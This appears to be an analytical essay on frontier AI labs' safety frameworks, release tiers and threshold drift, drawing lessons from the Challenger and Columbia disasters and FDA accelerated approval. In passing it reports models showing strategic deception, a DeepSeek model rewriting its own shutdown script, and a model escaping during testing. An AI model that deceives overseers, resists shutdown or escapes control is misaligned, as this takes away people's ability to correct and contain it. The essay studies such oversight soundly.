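| What Google must do | Assess the model more closely and plan a response | Apply safeguards as needed and assess the remaining risk | The same, with a safety case |
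| Approval before external release | None specified | "Appropriate governance function" | "Appropriate governance function" |

A safety case is a structured, checkable argument that safeguards have reduced a risk to an acceptable level. Google also recommends a specific security level for each critical level, to protect the model from theft. For tracked levels, security only has to be "adequate", which Google may judge by what it or other companies apply to similar models.

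Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, updated when version 3.1 came out, that the new levels should help Google find less extreme risks sooner. The history of the stealth level suggests another benefit, which is that Google takes on more duties. The level's definition is almost word for word that of an earlier, exploratory critical level called "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1". Google had no explicit rule for deciding whether the risk was acceptable once a model reached that earlier level. "Tracked" is a less alarming name, but Google must now reassess the risk periodically and approve high-risk internal uses, such as letting the model automate AI research, as well as external releases.

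Cybersecurity has a critical level but no tracked level, although Gemini models have repeatedly reached the cybersecurity alert threshold. Google says it may add tracked levels for other risks later. Until it adds one for cybersecurity, a Gemini model that reaches the alert threshold gets a closer look and a response plan, but under the framework, reaching that threshold doesn't mean anyone has to approve the model's release.

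Google's duty to inform outsiders is also narrow. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, the company aims to share relevant information with governments. The framework's disclosure rules don't mention alerts or tracked levels. But Google DeepMind says on its safety page that it publishes full results in safety reports and summaries in model cards, which is how the record of alerts became public.

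### The record of Gemini alerts

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers the first three models in the table. The details for the fourth come from *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policy documents.

| Model | Alert reached | Critical level reached? | Testing and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber | No | Further assessment; cyber safeguards |
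| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Cyber and CBRN | Cyber: no. CBRN: not ruled out at first, later judged no | Further analysis; safeguards in both fields |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Cyber | No | Harder cyber tests; safeguards in both fields |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cyber | No | Extra cyber tests because of 3 Pro's alert; safeguards in both fields |

The cyber tests for Gemini 3 Pro show what can happen after an alert. Google's challenges each tested one difficult step of an attack, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 hardest, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It solved two of those 11 through an unintended shortcut, but Google counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

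Google had expected these challenges to become too easy for models, so it had worked with an outside firm on 13 harder ones that simulate an attack from start to finish. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them. Google took this preliminary result to confirm that the model was below the critical level.

The strength of that evidence depends on how many attempts the model gets. Google gives it between 10 and 200 attempts at a challenge and counts the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. An attack that works once in 50 attempts on average has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts, but only about an 18% chance in 10.

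The harder tests also don't fully match the critical level, which concerns how much a model helps human attackers. Those attackers could carry out some steps themselves, so a model that can do nearly every difficult step but never completes an attack alone might still save them a lot of work. Google did ask experts to estimate how far AI could cut the cost of each phase of past attacks, and outside testers agreed that hard tasks remained difficult for the model. Even so, the older test, on which Gemini 3 Pro did very well, may be the better guide to how much the model could help a skilled attacker.

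### An alert that goes off every time

Four Gemini models in a row reached the cyber alert, so the alert no longer helps distinguish them. A model that solves 11 of 12 challenges has almost no room to improve on them, and any stronger successor will probably reach the same alert whether or not it is close to the critical level.

Google kept safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro both in cybersecurity, where the model had reached the alert threshold, and in CBRN, where it had not. That caution is sensible, but it means that reaching the threshold made no visible difference to whether the model had safeguards.

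The alert seems to have had more effect on testing. According to ConductAtlas, Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro further because its predecessor had reached the threshold. To keep the warning useful, Google could set a new alert on the harder challenges, for example when a model first completes an attack. It could also count how many stages of each attack a model finishes, since a model scores zero whether it fails at the first stage or the last.

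Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold in 2025, and Google could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, but Google had changed its method by then. The new method looks more directly at how much additional harm a model might cause in the real world, rather than mainly at the model's abilities.

Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on some biology tests, notably on questions about cloning DNA, and showed no significant change on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. The alert therefore probably ended more because of the new method than because the model was weaker. The new method may well be better, because exam-style questions are a poor measure of what someone can do in a laboratory, and experts who tried to get useful help from Gemini 3 Pro mostly found that it saved time without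 adding much that was new. But an outsider can't tell how the model would have done under the old threshold. When a company changes a threshold, it should publish how the same results compare with both the old and new versions.

### Gemini 4

Google released its Gemini 4 models in stages. Kovacs (2026) reported that Gemini 4 Argon went first to vetted cyber defenders through the company's Fairwind Program, in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. On October 29, Constantin (2026) described the same approach for Gemini 4 Carbon in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*. Twelve days later, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model's release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

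A staged release is a real restriction, and it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can use the same model to find them. But it is weak evidence of which verdict the model received, because a company might give defenders a head start with any model that is good at hacking.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies the new structure. It assesses CBRN and loss of control separately against the critical and tracked levels, but assesses cybersecurity only against the critical level. Google found that models had automated some parts of AI research, but it found no significant acceleration of the process as a whole. One of its critical levels requires AI progress to be substantially faster than in the past, so this finding would put Argon below that level.

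### Who checks Google's judgement

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first model in the table, in late March 2025 without a safety report. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google later published a model card, which an AI governance expert called "meager", according to a second Fortune article. A middle tier is of little use to outsiders if they learn of an alert only after the release.

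The report on Gemini 3 Pro was much fuller, with test scores, methods and a verdict for each field. Google also brought in outside testers, who used their own methods, but Google's staff decided what their findings meant for the verdict. For example, the testers found that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. Google's experts concluded that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its situation. Their conclusion is plausible, since the model had solved one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 on situational awareness. But they worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

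Google acknowledges in its framework that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. That is a fair reason not to give a formula, but Google also doesn't say who exercises the judgement, referring only to an "appropriate governance function" that approves a release. OpenAI names its Safety Advisory Group and says who can overrule it.

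*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the outside newsletter frontierrisk, highlights earlier tracking of some risks and a higher standard of security against misuse as improvements, but neither changes who makes the decision.

### OpenAI's "medium"

OpenAI's 2023 framework also had a middle tier. It rated models low, medium, high or critical in each category of risk, and a model could be released only if it rated medium or lower after safeguards. The difference between low and medium therefore had no effect on the release decision. In 2025 OpenAI removed both levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work on these risks.

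Removing the "medium" tier was procedurally reasonable. In Chow's rule, a middle outcome is worth having because it leads to a different action from the other two. "Medium" led to the same action as "low", so it described the model but wasn't a separate verdict.

A descriptive rating can still be useful to people outside the company. A move from low to medium in biology would have shown them that a model was getting closer to the level where OpenAI required stronger safeguards. Under the 2025 framework, a model just below High gets the same classification as one far below it, so readers have to compare test scores themselves to tell them apart.

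OpenAI could have kept the level and attached a requirement to it, such as retesting every more capable successor and publishing the results. That might have helped when it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025. OpenAI promoted the model as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks below the level that would have prevented its release. But Fortune reported that OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, saying that it was "not a frontier model" and that the company's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. That argument is somewhat persuasive if OpenAI had tested the stronger models thoroughly, but outsiders still did not know whether GPT-4.1 posed more risk than GPT-4o. Google handled Gemini 3.1 Pro better in this respect, because an alert on one model led to extra tests of the next.

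A lab can also act early without a formal tier, as OpenAI did when it prepared biological safeguards before its models reached High. With a tier, though, the work doesn't depend on somebody remembering to start it.

### DeepSeek's three levels

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its own policy on December 3, 2026. DeepSeek offers models through its website and programming interface, and also publishes their weights, the files people need to run a model on their own computers. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), hosting a model and publishing its weights now require separate approvals, so a model that is safe enough to host may not be safe enough to release for download.

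The distinction matters because once DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back or make people keep its filters. An evaluation by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, found that one DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off. DeepSeek had commissioned the evaluation, as Cheng (2026) noted in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. Whenever DeepSeek plans to publish a model, the new policy requires it to test that model without the service's filters.

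The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each field, DeepSeek compares a new model with other companies' models as well as its own and assigns a level. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes the conditions for publishing the weights:

| Level | The model's ability in the field | Conditions for publishing the weights |
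|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the relevant safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | At the frontier or beyond | Committee approval and a recorded safety margin between the remaining risk and DeepSeek's red line |

L2 is a middle verdict that requires real work, and the weights stay private unless the committee acts. L3 is closer to a block with an exception. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, use a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

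DeepSeek is also clearer than Google about who decides. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, legal, policy and product. It can invite outside experts when necessary. But its members work for DeepSeek, and the company only has to record the safety margin for an L3 model internally, so outsiders may be unable to check it.

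The levels depend on what competitors have released. Suppose a DeepSeek model scores 70 on a cyber test, the strongest open-weight model scores 65 and the best closed model scores 85. The DeepSeek model is L2. If a rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 75, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although it is as dangerous as before.

The argument for this rule is that attackers could already download the rival's model, so releasing a slightly weaker one adds little risk. Google uses a milder version of this argument when it considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are. But one careless release makes the next one easier. If several developers adopted the rule, each could cite the others' models as the reason its own needed no further review, and the level of ability that counts as ordinary would keep rising.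 A fixed limit would prevent this. DeepSeek's red lines might provide one, but only L2 and L3 models have to be checked against them.

Other frameworks tie their tiers more closely to risk. DeepSeek draws on categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The first version of that framework, in 2025, had a yellow zone between green and red, and a model in that zone needed stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Under a framework document on METR's website (2025), developers compare their results with "systemic risk tiers" before they decide whether to continue developing, release or use a model. Applying a tier during development should help, because a lab has more options before it finishes the model.

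Liu questions whether companies will keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek's first real test will come when the company wants to publish an L2 or L3 model that the committee has reason to hold back.

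## How exceptions become routine and conditions go unmet

A committee that approves one borderline model has a precedent for approving the next. Sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which introduced the term "normalization of deviance", shows how such precedents can lead to disaster. It examines NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 with a fault in its booster rocket joints that engineers had been studying for more than four years. Hot gas burned through one of the joints, and all seven crew members died.

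### Damage that became acceptable

Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint in the space shuttle's boosters, and the design assumed that hot gas would never reach them. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger disaster, described what happened when gas did reach them in its 1986 report.

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded an O-ring by 0.053 inches, about a fifth of its thickness | Investigated and kept flying |
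| December 1982 | The second ring might not work as a backup | Reclassified the joint as having no backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984 | More erosion | Accepted that some erosion would occur on future flights |
| April 1985 | One ring had failed to seal, and gas had damaged the ring behind it | Imposed a launch constraint in July, then waived it for every later flight |

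Engineering evidence supported the 1984 decision. An analysis put the greatest possible erosion at 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA therefore concluded in its problem record that erosion was no reason to stop launches. In April 1985, a ring in a different kind of joint lost 0.171 inches.

NASA used the term "launch constraint" for a problem serious enough to justify not launching. The O-ring problem was one, but NASA's booster manager could waive the constraint, and he did so before each flight, including Challenger's last. Five days before the disaster, someone marked the problem as closed in the tracking system.

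The commission concluded that the waivers compromised safety and that senior managers had not heard enough about them. Vaughan disagreed in part, finding that waivers were an ordinary procedure and that the people who signed them were following NASA's rules. The same sequence recurred: a sign of danger, an official acknowledgement of it, a technical review, a formal decision to accept the risk, and a launch. Each acceptance then became the standard for judging the next piece of damage. Her account is more worrying for a release board, because a board could go through the same sequence without anybody breaking a rule.

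NASA had argued that there was a safety factor of three because a ring had eroded only a third of the way to its centre. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion was "a clue that something was wrong".

The earlier safe landings were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Challenger was lost on the shuttle program's 25th flight. By the usual 95% standard, 24 flights without a disaster can't rule out a risk as high as 12% per flight. If a lab has released three models under the same exception without visible harm, the same standard can't rule out a risk as high as 63% per release.

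The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's boosters, advised against launching in the cold. NASA officials questioned their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The discussion of temperature had focused on flights with O-ring damage, which showed no clear pattern. The full record showed that all four earlier launches below 65°F had some damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. A release board that studies only its incidents could miss a pattern in the same way.

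### Foam

NASA's specifications also said that the shuttle's fuel tank should not shed debris that could damage the orbiter, the part that carried the crew. In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found photographic evidence that insulating foam had come off the tank on 65 of the 79 flights with usable images. Technicians repaired the dents in the orbiter after each landing, and NASA came to see foam loss mainly as a maintenance problem.

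In October 2002, a large piece of foam from one part of a space shuttle's fuel tank hit a booster. Managers asked for an analysis of the cause but did not classify the event as an "in-flight anomaly", although earlier known foam losses from that part had received that label. They then let the deadline for the analysis slip until after Columbia's launch. In January 2003, foam from the same part of the tank struck Columbia's left wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven.

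### Why careful review doesn't prevent it

The usual remedies for alarm fatigue, fewer warnings and more time for each, would have done little for NASA's engineers. A nurse with alarm fatigue may not look at the monitor at all, but the engineers measured the damaged O-rings to a thousandth of an inch, ran tests and wrote reports.

A lab can drift past its own limit when it judges each model against the last one it approved. Suppose the limit on a test of a dangerous capability is 40. The lab approves a model that scores 42 because that is almost 40, then one that scores 45 because that is close to 42, and later one that scores 49. No model is more than four points worse than the last approved one, yet the lab is now nine points over its limit. This can happen even if every review is thorough and honest. A board can catch the drift with fairly little effort by having someone who took no part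 in the earlier approvals compare each case with both the original limit and the previous case.

### Drugs approved on condition

Exceptions can also last because nobody finishes the work that was supposed to end them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long had this problem with accelerated approval. Since 1992 it has been able to approve drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. In return, the manufacturer generally has to run a confirmatory trial.

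The inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021, in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022). Of these, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials. Many of those approvals were recent, but 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, all at least five years old. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, manufacturers had withdrawn 10, and seven were still unresolved. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life in only 20 of the 46 cases. The FDA had converted some of the others on further indirect evidence, such as slower tumour growth.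 Most of these approvals reached a decision, but the test for meeting the condition was often easier than a patient might assume.

Even a failed trial did not end an approval quickly. The FDA approved Makena, a drug intended to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial published in 2019 found no benefit, and the FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020. The manufacturer contested the proposal, and the drug kept its approval until April 2023.

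In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug. By the time of approval, the FDA must set conditions for the trial, which may include enrolment targets and a completion date. Manufacturers must report progress about every six months. The law also created a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug.

Starting the trial early is probably the most valuable change. Once a drug is on sale, its manufacturer has little reason to hurry a trial that might end the sales, and patients have less reason to join a trial in which they may not get the drug. Release teams have a similar problem when they promise to make fixes after launch, because by then the engineers have moved on to the next version.

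### What a working condition needs

The drug record suggests that a condition needs four parts: someone responsible for the work, a deadline, a test of whether the work is complete, and a default that applies if the deadline passes. The default matters most because it determines who benefits from delay. Both before and after the 2022 reform, a drug with an overdue trial stayed on sale unless the FDA acted.

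In August 2026, OpenAI described an internal rule for cases where its monitoring system finds that an AI agent has probably violated a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The pause still depends on people carrying it out.

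OpenAI handled a larger condition less well. It had expected to write a standard before any model became Critical, but it released Astra without having published it.

| Condition | Owner | Deadline | Test of completion | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory drug trial | Manufacturer | Agreed date | Trial result that satisfies the FDA | Drug stays on sale until the FDA acts |
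| NASA's foam analysis | Shuttle programme | Moved past Columbia's launch | Explanation of the cause | Flights continue |
| OpenAI's monitoring alarm | Three teams | 30 minutes | Proof that the alarm is false | Teams should pause the activity |
| OpenAI's Critical standard | OpenAI | Before the first Critical model | A revised framework | None stated |

A team could let an AI agent's permissions expire by default. An agent released on condition that engineers fix its refund errors within 30 days would lose the ability to issue refunds on day 31 unless somebody had confirmed the fix. Shutting down the whole agent could hurt customers who depend on it, so the default should remove only the function that the condition concerns. Routinely extending the deadline would have the same effect as signing waivers.

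### What Anthropic's new policy replaced

Under Anthropic's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, if a model crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them later.

Anthropic abandoned that structure in Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The policy now has two lists (Anthropic, 2026). One contains the safeguards the company plans to adopt whatever its competitors do. The other maps capabilities to the stronger safeguards it thinks the whole industry would need. Anthropic also publishes goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, such as finding better ways to attack its own systems in testing. It will grade its progress towards these goals, but they aren't binding.

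Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report is supposed to explain what the company's models can do, how they might cause harm, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. It must also address any gap between Anthropic's safeguards and its recommendations for the industry.

Version 3.0 gives outsiders a fuller account of the risk but a weaker guarantee about what Anthropic will do. Under the 2025 policy, doubt about a threshold was enough to require the stricter safeguards before release. Under version 3.0, if the industry-wide list calls for a safeguard that Anthropic lacks, the company has to discuss the gap in public, but the gap doesn't by itself stop a release.

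Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy, with three further versions by the end of May:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | April 2 | Clarified the AI research threshold; stated that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | April 29 | Let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers; required regular briefings for the trust |
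| 3.3 | May 26 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons; refined how Anthropic reports on individual models between Risk Reports |

The trust is a body outside Anthropic's management that helps choose its board. Version 3.2 fixed a weakness, because the company would otherwise have chosen its reviewers without anyone else's approval. Version 3.0 requires outside review only in certain circumstances, and in February Anthropic said these did not yet apply to its current models.

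Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy clarifies the threshold that refers to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic says it means doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve. The clarification matters because researchers could become twice as productive while progress sped up much less, for example if they were short of computing power, so the clarified threshold would be harder to reach. Anthropic says it had meant this all along and that the change doesn't significantly alter the policy.

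### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On August 18, 2026, eleven days after saying that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated from 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching its highest thresholds. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in at Hugging Face.

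OpenAI's old framework focused mostly on release, but the break-in happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI wants the new framework to cover safeguards in training as well as release, and plans to involve outside organisations.

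OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new text by early December 2026. Entries on its *Safety* news page from October 7 to November 9 include a system for stopping AI workloads and revised rules for how its models should behave, but no new framework. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for safety standards that AI developers would share, but it doesn't replace the company's own rules for releasing a model.

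Who will apply those rules is also in dispute. The Financial Times reported in August that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The company says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Until OpenAI publishes the new text, it is working under a framework that it has said it needs to replace, plus extra requirements described in separate posts. These requirements are stricter than the old text in several respects, but outsiders now have to piece the rules together from several announcements, which makes it harder to spot when OpenAI has departed from them.

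### The labs' case

Anthropic argues that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it expected. Its main example is biology. The company's models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

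Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. But a lab that is unsure whether its model is dangerous has a weak case for asking others to act. Anthropic says that governments have moved slowly and that some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels may be impossible for one company to provide. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that meeting the strictest of RAND's security levels for protecting AI models is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

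Anthropic says it chose not to define level 4 so weakly that it would be easy to meet, because doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy. This is a fair point in its favour, since an open retreat is easier to criticise than a standard that has quietly become meaningless.

The ambiguity explains less of the change than it may seem to. Anthropic's old rule already treated a threshold as crossed when the results were in doubt, and the company says that applying the level 3 safeguards on this basis was feasible and reasonably cheap. The stronger argument for version 3.0 is that the next set of safeguards might be unaffordable or impossible, so the old rule might have forced Anthropic to stop while its competitors continued. *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (TIME, 2026) reported that the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made roughly this argument. People can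 reasonably disagree about it, but better tests would not settle the disagreement, because the argument is about competition and cost.

### The critics' case

Critics think the limit was moved when it started to matter. Chris Painter, policy director at the evaluation group METR, had read an early draft of version 3.0. He told TIME the change was understandable, but worried that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Something similar happened with the O-rings.

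Anthropic's log contains smaller changes that fit the criticism. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. In the same review, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that the tests in one area had not been designed to provide the safety margin its policy specified. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it should track compliance better.

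The change in May 2025 is harder to defend. The level 3 security standard already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. On May 14, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, and called the revision minor. Eight days later, it applied the standard for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4. A company may well be unable to stop such people, but Anthropic could have said so when it wrote the standard instead of a week before it had to comply.

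OpenAI's 2025 framework includes an exception that could loosen its requirements without a rewrite of the framework. The Decoder reported that if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that this doesn't increase the overall risk. OpenAI did announce the exception in advance, but this condition is hard to check because a company can nearly always argue that one more model adds little to an existing risk.

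### Telling recalibration from drift

Labs sometimes need to change their thresholds, because a test may turn out to measure the wrong thing or a safeguard may work better than expected. A loosened rule and a corrected one can look identical on paper, so telling them apart depends on the circumstances of the change.

The timing of a revision is the easiest thing to check. A lab that revises a threshold before it tests a model can't know whether the change will help that model pass. A revision made after a bad result needs a better explanation. Timing can be misleading, though. OpenAI began its rewrite after the Astra result, but most of the measures it announced with the rewrite were stricter, and a lab that tightens its rules after a scare is learning from it.

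The direction of a series of changes is therefore more informative than the date of any one of them. If a lab's thresholds were simply inaccurate, corrections should sometimes make them stricter and sometimes looser. If both were equally likely, six changes in a row would all loosen the rules only about 1.6% of the time. Anthropic's record is mixed, since it added a threshold for weapons development in March 2025 and strengthened outside review in April 2026. A count treats a reworded footnote as equal to the end of the if-then commitments, so readers also need to consider how much each change matters.

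To justify changing a rule, a lab should also have more evidence than having released several models with a certain weakness and seen no harm. A study showing that the weakness gives attackers no practical help would be much better evidence. As with Google's biology alert, the lab should publish its results under both the old rule and the new one.

Outside review helps most when reviewers see a change before it takes effect and can publish their objections. Painter gave Anthropic an outside opinion on the draft but had no power to delay the policy. The trust's new powers cover reviews of Risk Reports, so they do not include a veto over policy changes.

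By these standards, the insider exclusion of May 2025 looks most like drift. It loosened a rule just before the rule first applied, and the log contains no new evidence to support the change. Version 3.0 is harder to judge. Anthropic explained its reasons at length and acted before reaching the levels it considered unachievable. But it removed a commitment in the same month that it acknowledged how difficult it had become to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI research threshold.

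### What the law requires when a framework changes

Three US states have turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow the framework.

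New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and largely follows the Californian model. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). That is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so bad publicity may deter a large lab more than the fine.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The audits begin in 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could find a departure that the company had missed or chosen not to mention.

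California's rule lets a lab weaken its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days. The lab could therefore release a model under the weaker rule before outsiders learn of the change. Requiring labs to publish the justification 30 days before a looser rule takes effect would close that gap, with an exception for urgent changes that make the rules stricter.

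The labs have also separated their legal documents from their better-known policies. Anthropic uses a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, but said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The two OpenAI documents overlap, though OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and covers practices that go beyond the law. A lab could therefore probably loosen its voluntary policy without triggering the 30-day rule if it left the legal document unchanged. California bans misleading statements, so a lab can't safely claim to follow a voluntary policy that it has abandoned, but it can change the policy first and then describe the new one accurately.
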